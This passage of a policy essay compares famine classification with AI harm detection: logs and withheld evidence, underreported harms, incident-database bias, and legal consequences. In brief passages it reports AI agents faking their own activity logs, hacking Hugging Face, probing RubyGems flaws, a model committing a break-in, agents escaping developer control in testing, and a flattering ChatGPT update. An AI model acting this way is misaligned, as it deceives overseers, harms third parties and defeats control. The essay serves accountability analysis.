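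AI models can estimate hunger from rainfall, prices and satellite images. IFPRI accepts that they can help fill gaps but says reliable decisions still depend on regular data from the ground. Ferris's *Gaza and Sudan show why detecting famine cannot just be left to AI* reports that experts at FEWS NET also warned against replacing hunger monitoring with AI. Models are trained on past surveys, and researchers need new surveys to check whether the models still work. A model trained mostly on droughts might miss a famine in a besieged town because the crops around it are healthy.

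### Evidence outside the developer's logs

An AI developer's logs are usually the best evidence of what its model did. When outsiders cannot read them, the most obvious substitute is the victim's records. Like grave counts, these show an effect more clearly than its cause. Hugging Face, for example, could tell from its systems what an intruder had reached, but not whose agents were responsible.

A victim's records can also help investigators check the developer's. Investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and an agent would find it harder to alter records on a server it does not control. In the earlier hospital example, an investigator could ask doctors to reassess a sample of past patients without seeing the AI system's advice, then compare their assessments with that advice. The comparison could show that the system made more mistakes than the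 doctors, but not why.

Outside researchers can sometimes detect an incident that neither the developer nor the victim has reported. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit flaws. If the company searched complete logs and found no attempt, that would be good evidence that there was none. If the relevant logs were missing, the right finding would be that nobody can tell. "Could not confirm" fits both cases, so a regulator should ask the company which one applies.

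Preserving data lets someone answer such questions later. One of Anthropic's models carried out a break-in in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the evidence would have been gone by May. Developers would also need to keep the exact version of the model and its instructions, so that investigators could run it again under similar conditions. But a repeat run may turn out differently, because models often give varying responses to the same input.

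Keeping everything is risky because logs can contain users' private conversations and other companies' secrets. A developer could keep the logs itself and give an outside body a digital fingerprint of them each day. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. It would expose later tampering, but not entries that were already false or missing when the developer made the fingerprint.

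### Whether withheld evidence should count against the holder

Courts have dealt with missing evidence for centuries. In the 1722 English case *Armory v Delamirie*, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. Because the court could not examine the stones to value them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

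US federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. A judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep the other side from using them, not if it was merely careless.

A developer's refusal to share its logs is stronger evidence of harm when innocent developers rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's model has caused serious harm, and that 90% of developers whose models have done so would withhold their logs. If 60% of innocent developers would also withhold them, to protect trade secrets or on legal advice, a refusal raises the chance of serious harm to 27%. If 10% of innocent developers would, a refusal raises it to 69%.

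A regulator can learn more from a company's refusal to share data if it first removes the innocent reasons for refusing. For example, if an inspector can read the logs in confidence on the company's premises, trade secrets become a much weaker excuse.

Counting obstruction as evidence of famine would weaken the incentive that de Zwarte and colleagues describe for restricting access. The IPC already accepts weaker evidence from areas aid workers cannot reach, but it still requires some direct evidence and does not treat missing data as a sign of famine.

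The committee has good reasons for this restraint. Floods and bandits can also keep survey teams out, and in a war, two armies may each blame the other for closing the road. If the committee classified a famine because a government had refused access, the classification would no longer mean there was good evidence of hunger and deaths. Donors might then trust even a well-measured finding less, and starving people elsewhere would suffer as a result. The committee can instead report that it could not reach a finding and name whoever refused access.

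The case for a presumption is stronger when the missing data concern an AI developer rather than a population in need of food, because the developer controls its own records. But a presumption could encourage baseless accusations, since anyone could make a claim and demand the logs. It could also punish a small company that never kept detailed logs, or reward one that deliberately kept none. Legislators could avoid much of this by first specifying which records developers must keep, and by requiring some outside evidence before a refusal to share them counts against a developer.

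A presumption is also safer when it concerns one disputed fact. In the Hugging Face case, a regulator with the right powers could treat May 2026, when OpenAI detected irregular activity, as the date of discovery unless the company showed otherwise. Reporting deadlines would then run from May. Companies might respond by admitting less in public, so the regulator would need access to their detection records.

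## People whose harm is not counted

A regulator asks for a company's logs only if it already suspects harm, and many harms never raise that suspicion. People who lack voice know about the harm, but nobody has to listen to them. When people lack visibility, nobody can see the harm or its cause, perhaps not even those who suffer it.

In the hospital example, a patient who complains that the hospital sent her home too soon and gets no answer lacks voice, while a patient who gets sicker at home and blames bad luck lacks visibility. Both problems occur in famines. Families in Zamzam knew without a survey that their children were hungry. But a mother in the Dutch Hunger Winter could not have known that hunger had made her baby lighter, because only a comparison of many births could show it.

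An office with a duty to answer complaints would help the patient who complained, but not the one who blamed bad luck and so had no complaint to make. Someone would have to search the hospital's records to find people like her.

A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and the "Global Majority" argues that harmed groups in very different regions share a lack of power to raise the alarm and get redress. This describes people who know what harmed them but can't make themselves heard. It fits less well when the cause is hidden, because a rich patient sent home by faulty software may know no more about the cause than a poor one.

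### Why Sen thought democracies avoid famine

Amartya Sen, who wrote about Bengal's undeclared famine, argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy.

1. Famines are cheap to prevent. They rarely strike more than 5–10% of a population, and those people normally receive no more than about 3% of national income. A government can replace that income by paying for temporary work.
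2. Rulers do not starve in famines. If they face no elections and no critical newspapers, they lose little when other people starve.
3. A free press tells the government and the public where people are going hungry.
4. Elections and opposition parties make it costly to ignore that news.
5. A government that faces both a free press and elections will therefore act in time.

In the terms used here, the press provides visibility and elections provide voice. Sen's main evidence was a comparison of India and China. India had repeated famines under British rule but no large one after independence in 1947. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in 1973, public works quickly employed about five million people. In China, a famine between 1958 and 1961 killed close to 30 million people, by Sen's estimate. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and without a free press to expose the shortage,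 the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise. If a famine strikes 5–10% of the population, most voters are not hungry, and they may not care about those who are. Alex de Waal, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter on famine thresholds, argues in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that democracy prevents famine only where the public treats famine as a political scandal. Sudan had an elected government and a fairly free press in 1988, when famine during the civil war killed very large numbers of southerners, who had little political weight in Khartoum. Other critics cite Niger in 2005, where the elected president dismissed reports of famine and said his people looked well fed.

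Sen's defenders can reply that Sudan was not a functioning democracy, or that Niger's crisis was not a famine. Both replies are arguable, but if defenders can define away every counterexample, no evidence could disprove the claim. It is better supported as a strong tendency than as a law.

Sen raised a different limit, which matters more for AI. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause as many extra deaths every eight years as China's great famine had. Indian newspapers and voters tolerated this slow hunger, although they would not tolerate a famine. The press is good at exposing sudden harm to people readers pity, but much worse at exposing harm that builds up quietly.

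### Letting affected communities choose the measures

Voters have hardly any say over what officials measure. In *A number that learned how not to scream*, Karimou (2026) argues that aid organisations should judge their work in conflict zones by whether people feel safe, trusting and respected, using indicators that those people define. Karimou works for Nonviolent Peaceforce, a charity that protects civilians, so the proposal would require changes in Karimou's own field.

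The evidence comes largely from Ground Truth Solutions, an organisation that asks people in crises about the aid they receive. In Haiti, only 14% of people felt informed about the aid available, against an expected 98%. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, around half of recipients thought aid was distributed unfairly. Many agencies already collected feedback, but local staff said they had no authority to change a programme in response.

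As an alternative, Karimou describes the Peace Impact Framework, which the charity Search for Common Ground developed with more than 180 organisations in 45 countries. It has ten indicators, and each community decides what they mean locally. Similar consultation could change what officials count when a government automates its decisions. An agency might measure how much money it recovers, while claimants might want to know how many of its letters explain the reason for a debt and how to challenge it.

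Local measures are harder to compare, and comparability is the famine threshold's main strength. People can also get so used to bad conditions that they stop reporting them. Sen often cited a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. The widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal and were almost certainly not healthier, so a threshold that relied only on their answers would have missed them.

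Communities are therefore well placed to decide what counts as a harm, but measuring its extent may require a doctor, a statistician or a comparison with another place.

### Automated accusations in three democracies

Governments in the Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan each used automated systems that wrongly accused large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud. All three places had elections and a free press.

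The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance. From the mid-2000s it often reclaimed a whole year's money over a small error, such as a missing signature, which left some parents tens of thousands of euros in debt. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years trying to find out why. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised it to compensate the families, but managers set her memo aside.

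Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary inquiry reported "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had removed more than 2,000 of the affected parents' children from their homes, though it did not establish how many removals the debts had caused. In late 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

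From 2013 the tax authority also used machine learning, meaning software that finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules a person wrote. The software scored benefit applications for risk, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not learn the reasons for the score. Machine learning helped choose whom the authority investigated, but human investigators had singled out the Eindhoven families, and the harsh repayment rule was older than the software.

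Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits. The averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported no income, so she would appear to owe money. The government expected people in her position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

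Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such rulings, so the decision helped almost nobody else. The government conceded that debts based on averaging were unlawful only in November 2019, when it faced a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid. The Federal Court later found that the scheme had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

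Michigan's system, MiDAS, followed fixed rules too. It compared unemployment claims with employers' records and sent questionnaires about any discrepancy, often to online accounts that people no longer used. If someone did not reply within ten days, the system could find that they had committed fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds. A state review finished in 2017 concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings that involved staff. Michigan agreed to a US$20 million settlement in 2022.

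| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning? | Yes, in part, from 2013 | No | No |
| Number harmed | More than 40,000 parents, plus their children | About 433,000 people | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings |
| Years before official recognition | Five for the Eindhoven families (2014–2019); over a decade for some others | Four (2015–2019) | More than three (2013–2017) |
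| Who established the facts | A lawyer, journalists, the ombudsman and members of parliament | A tribunal member, legal aid lawyers, the courts and a royal commission | Claimants' lawyers and a trade union, then state auditors and the agency's own review |

Most of these people could see part of the harm, because they had a letter demanding money, but they lacked a way to make themselves heard. The agency that handled their benefits had accused them of cheating, and they had to prove their innocence to that same agency. Australia's royal commission found that a minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Other recipients might reasonably have kept quiet after that.

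The people harmed could not see that their cases were part of a pattern. A mother in Eindhoven did not know how many other families had received the same letter, and an Australian who paid a false debt might have assumed that the government's figures were right. In Michigan, some people learned of the fraud finding against them only when the state took their wages. Lawyers with several clients were often the first to notice that the cases were similar.

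Sen's mechanism eventually worked, and even brought down the Dutch cabinet, but it took years because the victims were a minority whom many voters suspected of fraud and each debt looked like a private dispute. The table also shows that an incident register limited to machine learning would leave out the Australian and Michigan cases, although claimants in all three places had much the same experience.

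The Dutch case is also hard to define as an "incident". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that editors could not tell exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families who had lost children to foster care. A database can count the case as one scandal or as tens of thousands of injured families, and that choice greatly changes its total.

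### Hate speech in a language Facebook barely monitored

By 2018 about 18 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, and it was the main source of news for many of them. Machine-learning software helped decide which posts they saw. Reuters reported that year that the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015. Posts that urged people to kill the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, or called them dogs could stay up for years.

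In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. MSF estimated that at least 6,700 people died violently in the first month. A UN fact-finding mission described Facebook's response to hate speech as slow and ineffective. In November 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. By then it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

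The Rohingya had almost no voice. Most had no citizenship, and the authorities had barred most of them from voting in the 2015 election that brought a civilian government to power. They were the targets of the posts, so a survey of satisfied Facebook users would not have revealed the danger to them.

Local groups and outside researchers could see the hate speech, and several warned Facebook about it from 2013 onwards. It was mainly Facebook that couldn't see the harm, because it had hired almost nobody who could read the posts. That problem is much easier to fix than a harm nobody can detect.

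How much Facebook contributed to the killings is still uncertain. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and it would probably have attacked them anyway. The UN mission called for an independent study of the link and regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. A certifier would also have lacked those figures, because neither Facebook nor anyone else had counted the posts while they were spreading. Rohingya refugees sued the company in 2021.

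### How AI incident databases find their cases

Public databases, which might catch harms that companies miss, depend mostly on the press. The OECD's monitor takes its cases from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A language model then sorts the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, usually after coming across an article.

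*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages that a harm has to pass to be counted. Someone must be able to detect it, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition.

Small disadvantages at each stage multiply. If a harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages, about 26% of cases reach the database. If the chance is 40%, only 0.4% do. A harm half as likely to pass each stage therefore appears 64 times rarer, even if it is equally common. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply to an American user to reach the database easily. They expect this to be hard for harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where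 few people speak English.

Several studies have measured the resulting bias. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined two databases as they stood in May 2024. In the AIAAIC repository, a British-based collection of AI incidents and controversies, the United States, the United Kingdom and China accounted for about 59% of cases, and the United States alone for 47%. In the AI Incident Database, seven submitters, counting all anonymous reports as one, supplied 70% of incidents. The eight most common news sources all published in English.

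Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for only about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Lower use of AI may explain part of the gap. But the paper also cites research finding that models tend to behave less safely in languages with little written material to train on, many of which are African. Some of the people with the weakest protection may therefore also be the least likely to appear in the data.

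The number of AI incidents recorded in a region can rise because someone starts looking for them. In early 2026 Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, searched news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe for missed cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 records added between February and April. At least ten came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, including fake videos of well-known doctors selling medicines. Those countries have about 14 million people, less than 0.2% of the world's population, but supplied 9% of the new records. Many of the videos dated from 2023 and 2024, and the increase came from Atherton's search rather than a sudden rise in danger in the Balkans. Atherton had also personally submitted 23% of the incidents that Agarwal and Nene counted.

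The press has a similar bias in reporting natural disasters. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compares German news about landslides with two international disaster catalogues and finds too many reports from southern and western Europe and too few from South-Eastern Asia. Earlier research cited in *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) found that a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to get Western coverage. Landslide researchers can check the news against an independent catalogue. No such catalogue exists for AI harms, so researchers can show that the databases are lopsided but not how many cases are missing.

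Press coverage also favours certain kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone can report. A journalist, litigant, regulator or platform described every case in the study, and no record contained a child's own account. OECD researchers have also found that the share of coverage each theme receives changes over time, so a drop in reports about one harm may mean only that editors have turned to other topics.

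These databases are still useful for showing that a kind of harm exists and how it happens. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), for example, compares documented cases without treating them as a representative sample. Using the databases to decide whether a threshold has been reached is much riskier, because a low count may mean either that little harm occurred or that harm went unreported.

### Harm spread across a billion users

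A harm that affects one in 100,000 users of a product with a billion users reaches 10,000 people. Spread over 50 countries and a year, that is about four people a week in each country, so a doctor would be unlikely to see two of them.

Medicine has faced this problem with common illnesses. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are so common that doctors could not tell which ones the drug had caused. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial compared patients taking it with patients taking a dummy pill. David Graham, a scientist at the US drug regulator, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

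AI companies already run similar comparisons by giving different users different versions of a product. In April 2025 OpenAI tested several updates to ChatGPT and released one that made people more likely to return each day. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become far too flattering. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

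Such a company could run a test large enough to detect a rare harm. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users would have a mental health crisis in a given period anyway, and a new version raises this to 11. The groups using the old and new versions would each need about eight million users for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, but an outside researcher could hardly recruit so many. However, chat logs do not include hospital admissions, so the company would have to rely on signs of distress in conversations or get permission to consult medical records.

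OpenAI began publishing figures on its users' mental health in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares came to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some may have belonged to more than one group.

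OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February but did not update those totals or give a new figure for the share of users in distress. If 0.15% still applied, about 1.35 million users a week would show signs of suicidal planning. Another 2026 page from OpenAI reports that the safety of replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% in a test of its current default model. How many replies remain unsafe is unclear, because a 39% relative improvement could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to 97%. OpenAI issued its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

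These figures count people in distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, according to US government surveys, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people. Some may have found the conversation helpful. A harm threshold would need an estimate of how many people got worse because of the chatbot, which OpenAI's percentages do not provide.

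Reporters can find only a few of the people who may have been harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's sample implied that 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The two figures measure different things, but more reporting could not have closed a gap that large.

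Sometimes the company holds the only record. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Before her death, nobody close to her could have reported what the chatbot was telling her.

### Whether thresholds should count totals over time

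California counts victims only within a single incident. A threshold could instead add up cases over a year, but it would need a rule for which cases belong together. The AI Incident Database already has one. According to Paeth and colleagues, it treats cases as variants of one incident if they involve the same AI systems, have the same causes and produce similar harms. Under that rule, 60 injuries in 60 cities could count together if the same fault in the same model caused them.

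A yearly total would still mislead without a rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when Americans came to them for support. The researchers combined OpenAI's percentages with figures on web traffic and users, and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT.

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
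|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | About 33% |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

Chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of bad replies rose by about two-thirds because many more people used them. The assumptions are rough, and the study gives a probability of only 59% to its conclusion that use rose while harm per use did not. Most bad replies also presumably led to no injury. Still, the example shows why a single number would not be enough. A threshold based only on the rate would have shown an improvement in a year when more people received dangerous replies. If the threshold used only the total, every popular product would eventually cross it, even one that prevented more suicides than it contributed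 to.

An AI regulator could publish both totals and rates, as the IPC does, and set a limit for each. For example, it might require an investigation when a total crosses its limit and changes to the product when a rate does.

### Who may complain for others

In the three benefits scandals, individuals rarely made much progress alone. A trade union and a legal centre sued over Michigan's system, and a legal aid office brought the case that ended Australia's income averaging. Even fewer people are able to pursue claims over harms to society, because each person loses only a little.

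*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must cover risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

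The incidents came from public databases, so the study shares their bias towards newsworthy events, and it includes only companies that file with the commission. But its explanation, that a harm enters the filings when someone can make the company pay for it, is convincing. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Under the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so a patients' group could complain about a hospital's software without finding a patient who had mistaken the harm for bad luck. The group would still have to allege a breach of the Act, and software can harm people without breaching it. California, by contrast, does not have to review reports from the public.

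There are good reasons for some limits on who can complain. An organisation may claim to speak for people who disagree with it, or draw attention to victims who would prefer privacy. Rivals could use complaints to harass one another, and a small regulator could receive more than it could handle. The famine system partly addresses these problems by restricting who can request a review. A similar list for AI could include ombudsmen, trade unions, patients' groups and legal aid offices, though groups like the Rohingya may have no organisation that a regulator would recognise.

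People should also be able to complain about thinly spread harm by showing a pattern, without naming a victim. In the earlier example, the pooled records of the ten hospitals would justify an investigation even though nobody could say which patients would otherwise have stayed. A rule that required one patient to prove that the software caused her injury would exclude harm that can be seen only in the pooled records.

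## What a declaration sets in motion

No law obliges any government to send food to an area found to be in famine. A famine classification "does not trigger any formal response", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn wrote in 2025. Unlike declarations under British India's Famine Codes, today's classifications have an effect only if donors, governments or judges choose to act on them.

### Legal duties and evidence

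"Famine" is not a legal term, as de Waal (2025) notes in *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation*. The legal duties that bear on starvation apply whether or not anyone has classified a famine. Scoop's *Member States' obligations to help Horn of Africa* reports that during an earlier crisis there, Jean Ziegler, then the UN's independent expert on the right to food, argued that a human rights treaty already obliged its members to respond quickly to food emergencies. The laws of war forbid armies to starve civilians, and every state has a duty to ensure respect for those laws. A speaker at a workshop described in ELAC's *The Role of Law & Policy in Confronting Conflict-Induced Hunger* (2022) argued that if the ban on starvation is one of the few rules that no state may set aside, a serious breach would oblige other states to cooperate to end it.

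These duties are hard to enforce. In 2018, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2417, which condemned starvation as a method of warfare. According to Action Against Hunger's *What can we do to implement UNSCR 2417* (2025), the resolution has not significantly changed how armies fight.

A famine finding can still serve as evidence in court. Starvation was long absent from international courts, as Kulamadayil (2024) writes in *Global Starvation Governance and International Law*, but the war in Gaza changed that. In March 2024 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, cited the IPC's warning of imminent famine when it ordered Israel to ensure that aid could enter unhindered. That November the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister for alleged crimes that included using starvation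 as a method of warfare.

Both courts acted before August 2025, when the IPC first classified part of Gaza as in famine. The war crime consists of deliberately depriving civilians of what they need to survive, so prosecutors have to prove intent, but not that an area passed the three famine thresholds. An IPC classification can help show how badly people suffered but not why.

### How much money follows

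The Better World Campaign, a group that promotes American support for the UN, holds that IPC declarations release funding and speed up the global response (Better World Campaign's *Expert insights from Vincent Valdmanis*). The Feinstein International Center tested this idea on 16 famine findings and warnings from 2011 to 2022, comparing donors' funding in the four months before and after each. It found little support for it outside Somalia in 2011. Funding rose after seven of the 16 and fell after nine. These cases show how widely the results varied:

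| Finding or warning | Four months before | Four months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine, South Sudan, February 2017 | $343 million | $495 million | +45% |
| Famine likely, South Sudan (Pibor), late 2020 | $249 million | $197 million | −21% |
| Risk of famine, South Sudan, February 2016 | $264 million | $541 million | +105% |
| Risk of famine, Ethiopia (Tigray), July 2021 | $737 million | $588 million | −20% |
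| Risk of famine, Madagascar, July 2021 | $70 million | $47 million | −33% |
| People in Phase 5, Yemen, March 2022 | $342 million | $950 million | +177% |

The amounts are for whole countries, and some of the changes probably had little to do with the finding. Donors say they settle most of their humanitarian budgets long before the money arrives, though most keep some in reserve. In Yemen, funding nearly tripled after March 2022, but the total for the year was much the same as in 2021. Madagascar's funding fell at first, then rose substantially the following year. A four-month comparison can therefore miss a slow response, or show what looks like a fast response but is only the timing of donors' budgets.

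The fear of famine can also raise money for several countries at once. *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies* (Maxwell and Hailey, 2020) reports that the US Congress added $990 million in 2017 because of the risk of famine in Somalia, South Sudan, Nigeria and Yemen. Only South Sudan had a declared famine that year.

### South Sudan in 2017

On 20 February 2017, three UN agencies declared famine in parts of South Sudan, where they said about 100,000 people faced starvation, according to the research institute IISD. De Waal argued in the World Peace Foundation's *On the Significance of the Declaration of Famine in South Sudan* that there had probably also been a famine the year before, but that a government representative on the IPC's analysis group had not wanted one declared. He called the 2017 declaration a political act "intended to impel action" and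 a test of whether such acts work.

The famine declaration appeared to work. From March to May, aid reached about half the people in the three worst-affected counties each month, according to FEWS NET's *Extreme food insecurity persists despite the influx of humanitarian assistance* (2017). By June the famine criteria no longer applied in Leer and Mayendit, the two counties where the UN had declared famine. UNICEF's *South Sudan Humanitarian Situation Report* (2017) credited early detection and a large, immediate response with preventing further deaths. UNICEF had an interest in this explanation because it was part of the response, but the explanation may still be right.

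The funding figures do not show that the declaration brought in much new money. Donors gave $495 million in the four months from February 2017, less than the $541 million they gave in the same months of 2016, after only a warning that famine was possible. Yearly funding for South Sudan stayed at about $1.2 billion from 2016 to 2018. The Feinstein International Center found that agencies moved a lot of resources within the country, so the declaration may have mainly changed where the aid went.

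It is also unclear how much conditions improved. The committee had relied on professional judgement in February because the data did not meet the IPC's requirements. In March and April, surveys in Leer and a county to which many people had fled found death rates in the range for Phases 1 and 2. Such surveys usually count deaths over 90 days, so these would have included some weeks before most of the aid arrived. Either fewer people were dying in February than the committee feared, or the surveys missed the worst places. The Leer survey left out about 10,000 people on remote islands, and nobody collected the necessary data in Mayendit.

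FEWS NET called the effect of the aid "difficult to gauge" because people moved so often. The aid very probably saved lives, since markets in central Unity had almost nothing to sell. The declaration probably helped bring the aid there, but the evidence is too limited to show how many people would have died without it.

### Places that got less help

While famine receded in Leer and Mayendit, the number of people across South Sudan who struggled to find enough food rose from 4.9 million to 6 million, according to World Food Program USA's *South Sudan Famine Ebbs, But Situation Still Desperate As Hunger Spreads*. Moving aid to the famine areas could have contributed, but UN agencies attributed the increase to fighting, poor harvests, high prices and the yearly lean season (UN News' *As South Sudan famine ebbs, UN warns millions still face 'extreme hunger'*).

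The numbers also suggest that diverting food was not the main cause. UNICEF expected about 45,000 people to be in catastrophe that June and July, and 1.7 million in Phase 4. Cutting rations for everyone in Phase 4 by less than 3% would have freed enough food for all 45,000. In practice, agencies do not spread the loss so evenly. If a medical team or a helicopter goes to Leer, some other county loses it completely, and that county may be only just below the famine thresholds.

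In Sudan, the Zamzam finding changed government policy much sooner than it brought food. The government agreed to open the disputed border crossing from Chad in mid-August 2024, about two weeks after the IPC's announcement. A World Food Programme convoy did not reach the camp until November. Fighting stopped distributions there again in February 2025, and the Rapid Support Forces overran the camp in April.

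Carl Skau, the programme's acting head, later told the Security Council that it and other governments had failed to act on warnings about El Fasher. He called waiting for a famine declaration "a total failure of duty", according to Inter Press Service.

### Why stronger consequences meet more resistance

Maxwell and Hailey explain that donors and aid agencies, as well as governments, dislike the word "famine". Donors may have political aims, or may have already paid for a large relief effort. Aid agencies see famine as proof that their own response failed. The study also quotes a researcher who observed that India's ruling parties agreed that the word "starvation" "must be avoided at all cost".

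The more a declaration triggers, the stronger the motive to block it. In Bengal in 1943, declaring a famine would have obliged the provincial government to feed people, so it did not declare one. But the many warnings before Somalia's 2011 famine obliged nobody to act, and donors largely ignored them.

The contrast between Yemen and Sudan suggests that resistance also depends on who bears the consequences. A government is likely to fight a finding that could help prosecutors charge its leaders. Courts give famine findings more force, but also give governments at war another reason to keep survey teams out.

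### What has followed AI incidents

After a critical safety incident, California's SB 53 requires the developer only to file a confidential report, with a fine of up to $1 million for failing to do so. The law does not require the developer to stop using the model or compensate anyone.

The most serious action in California so far did not depend on the SB 53 threshold. State officials had said the attack on Hugging Face fell below it. A coalition of state attorneys general still demanded information from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then subpoenaed the company (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*) and sued it on 16 November. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the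 ones he considers risky (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta is suing OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had found.

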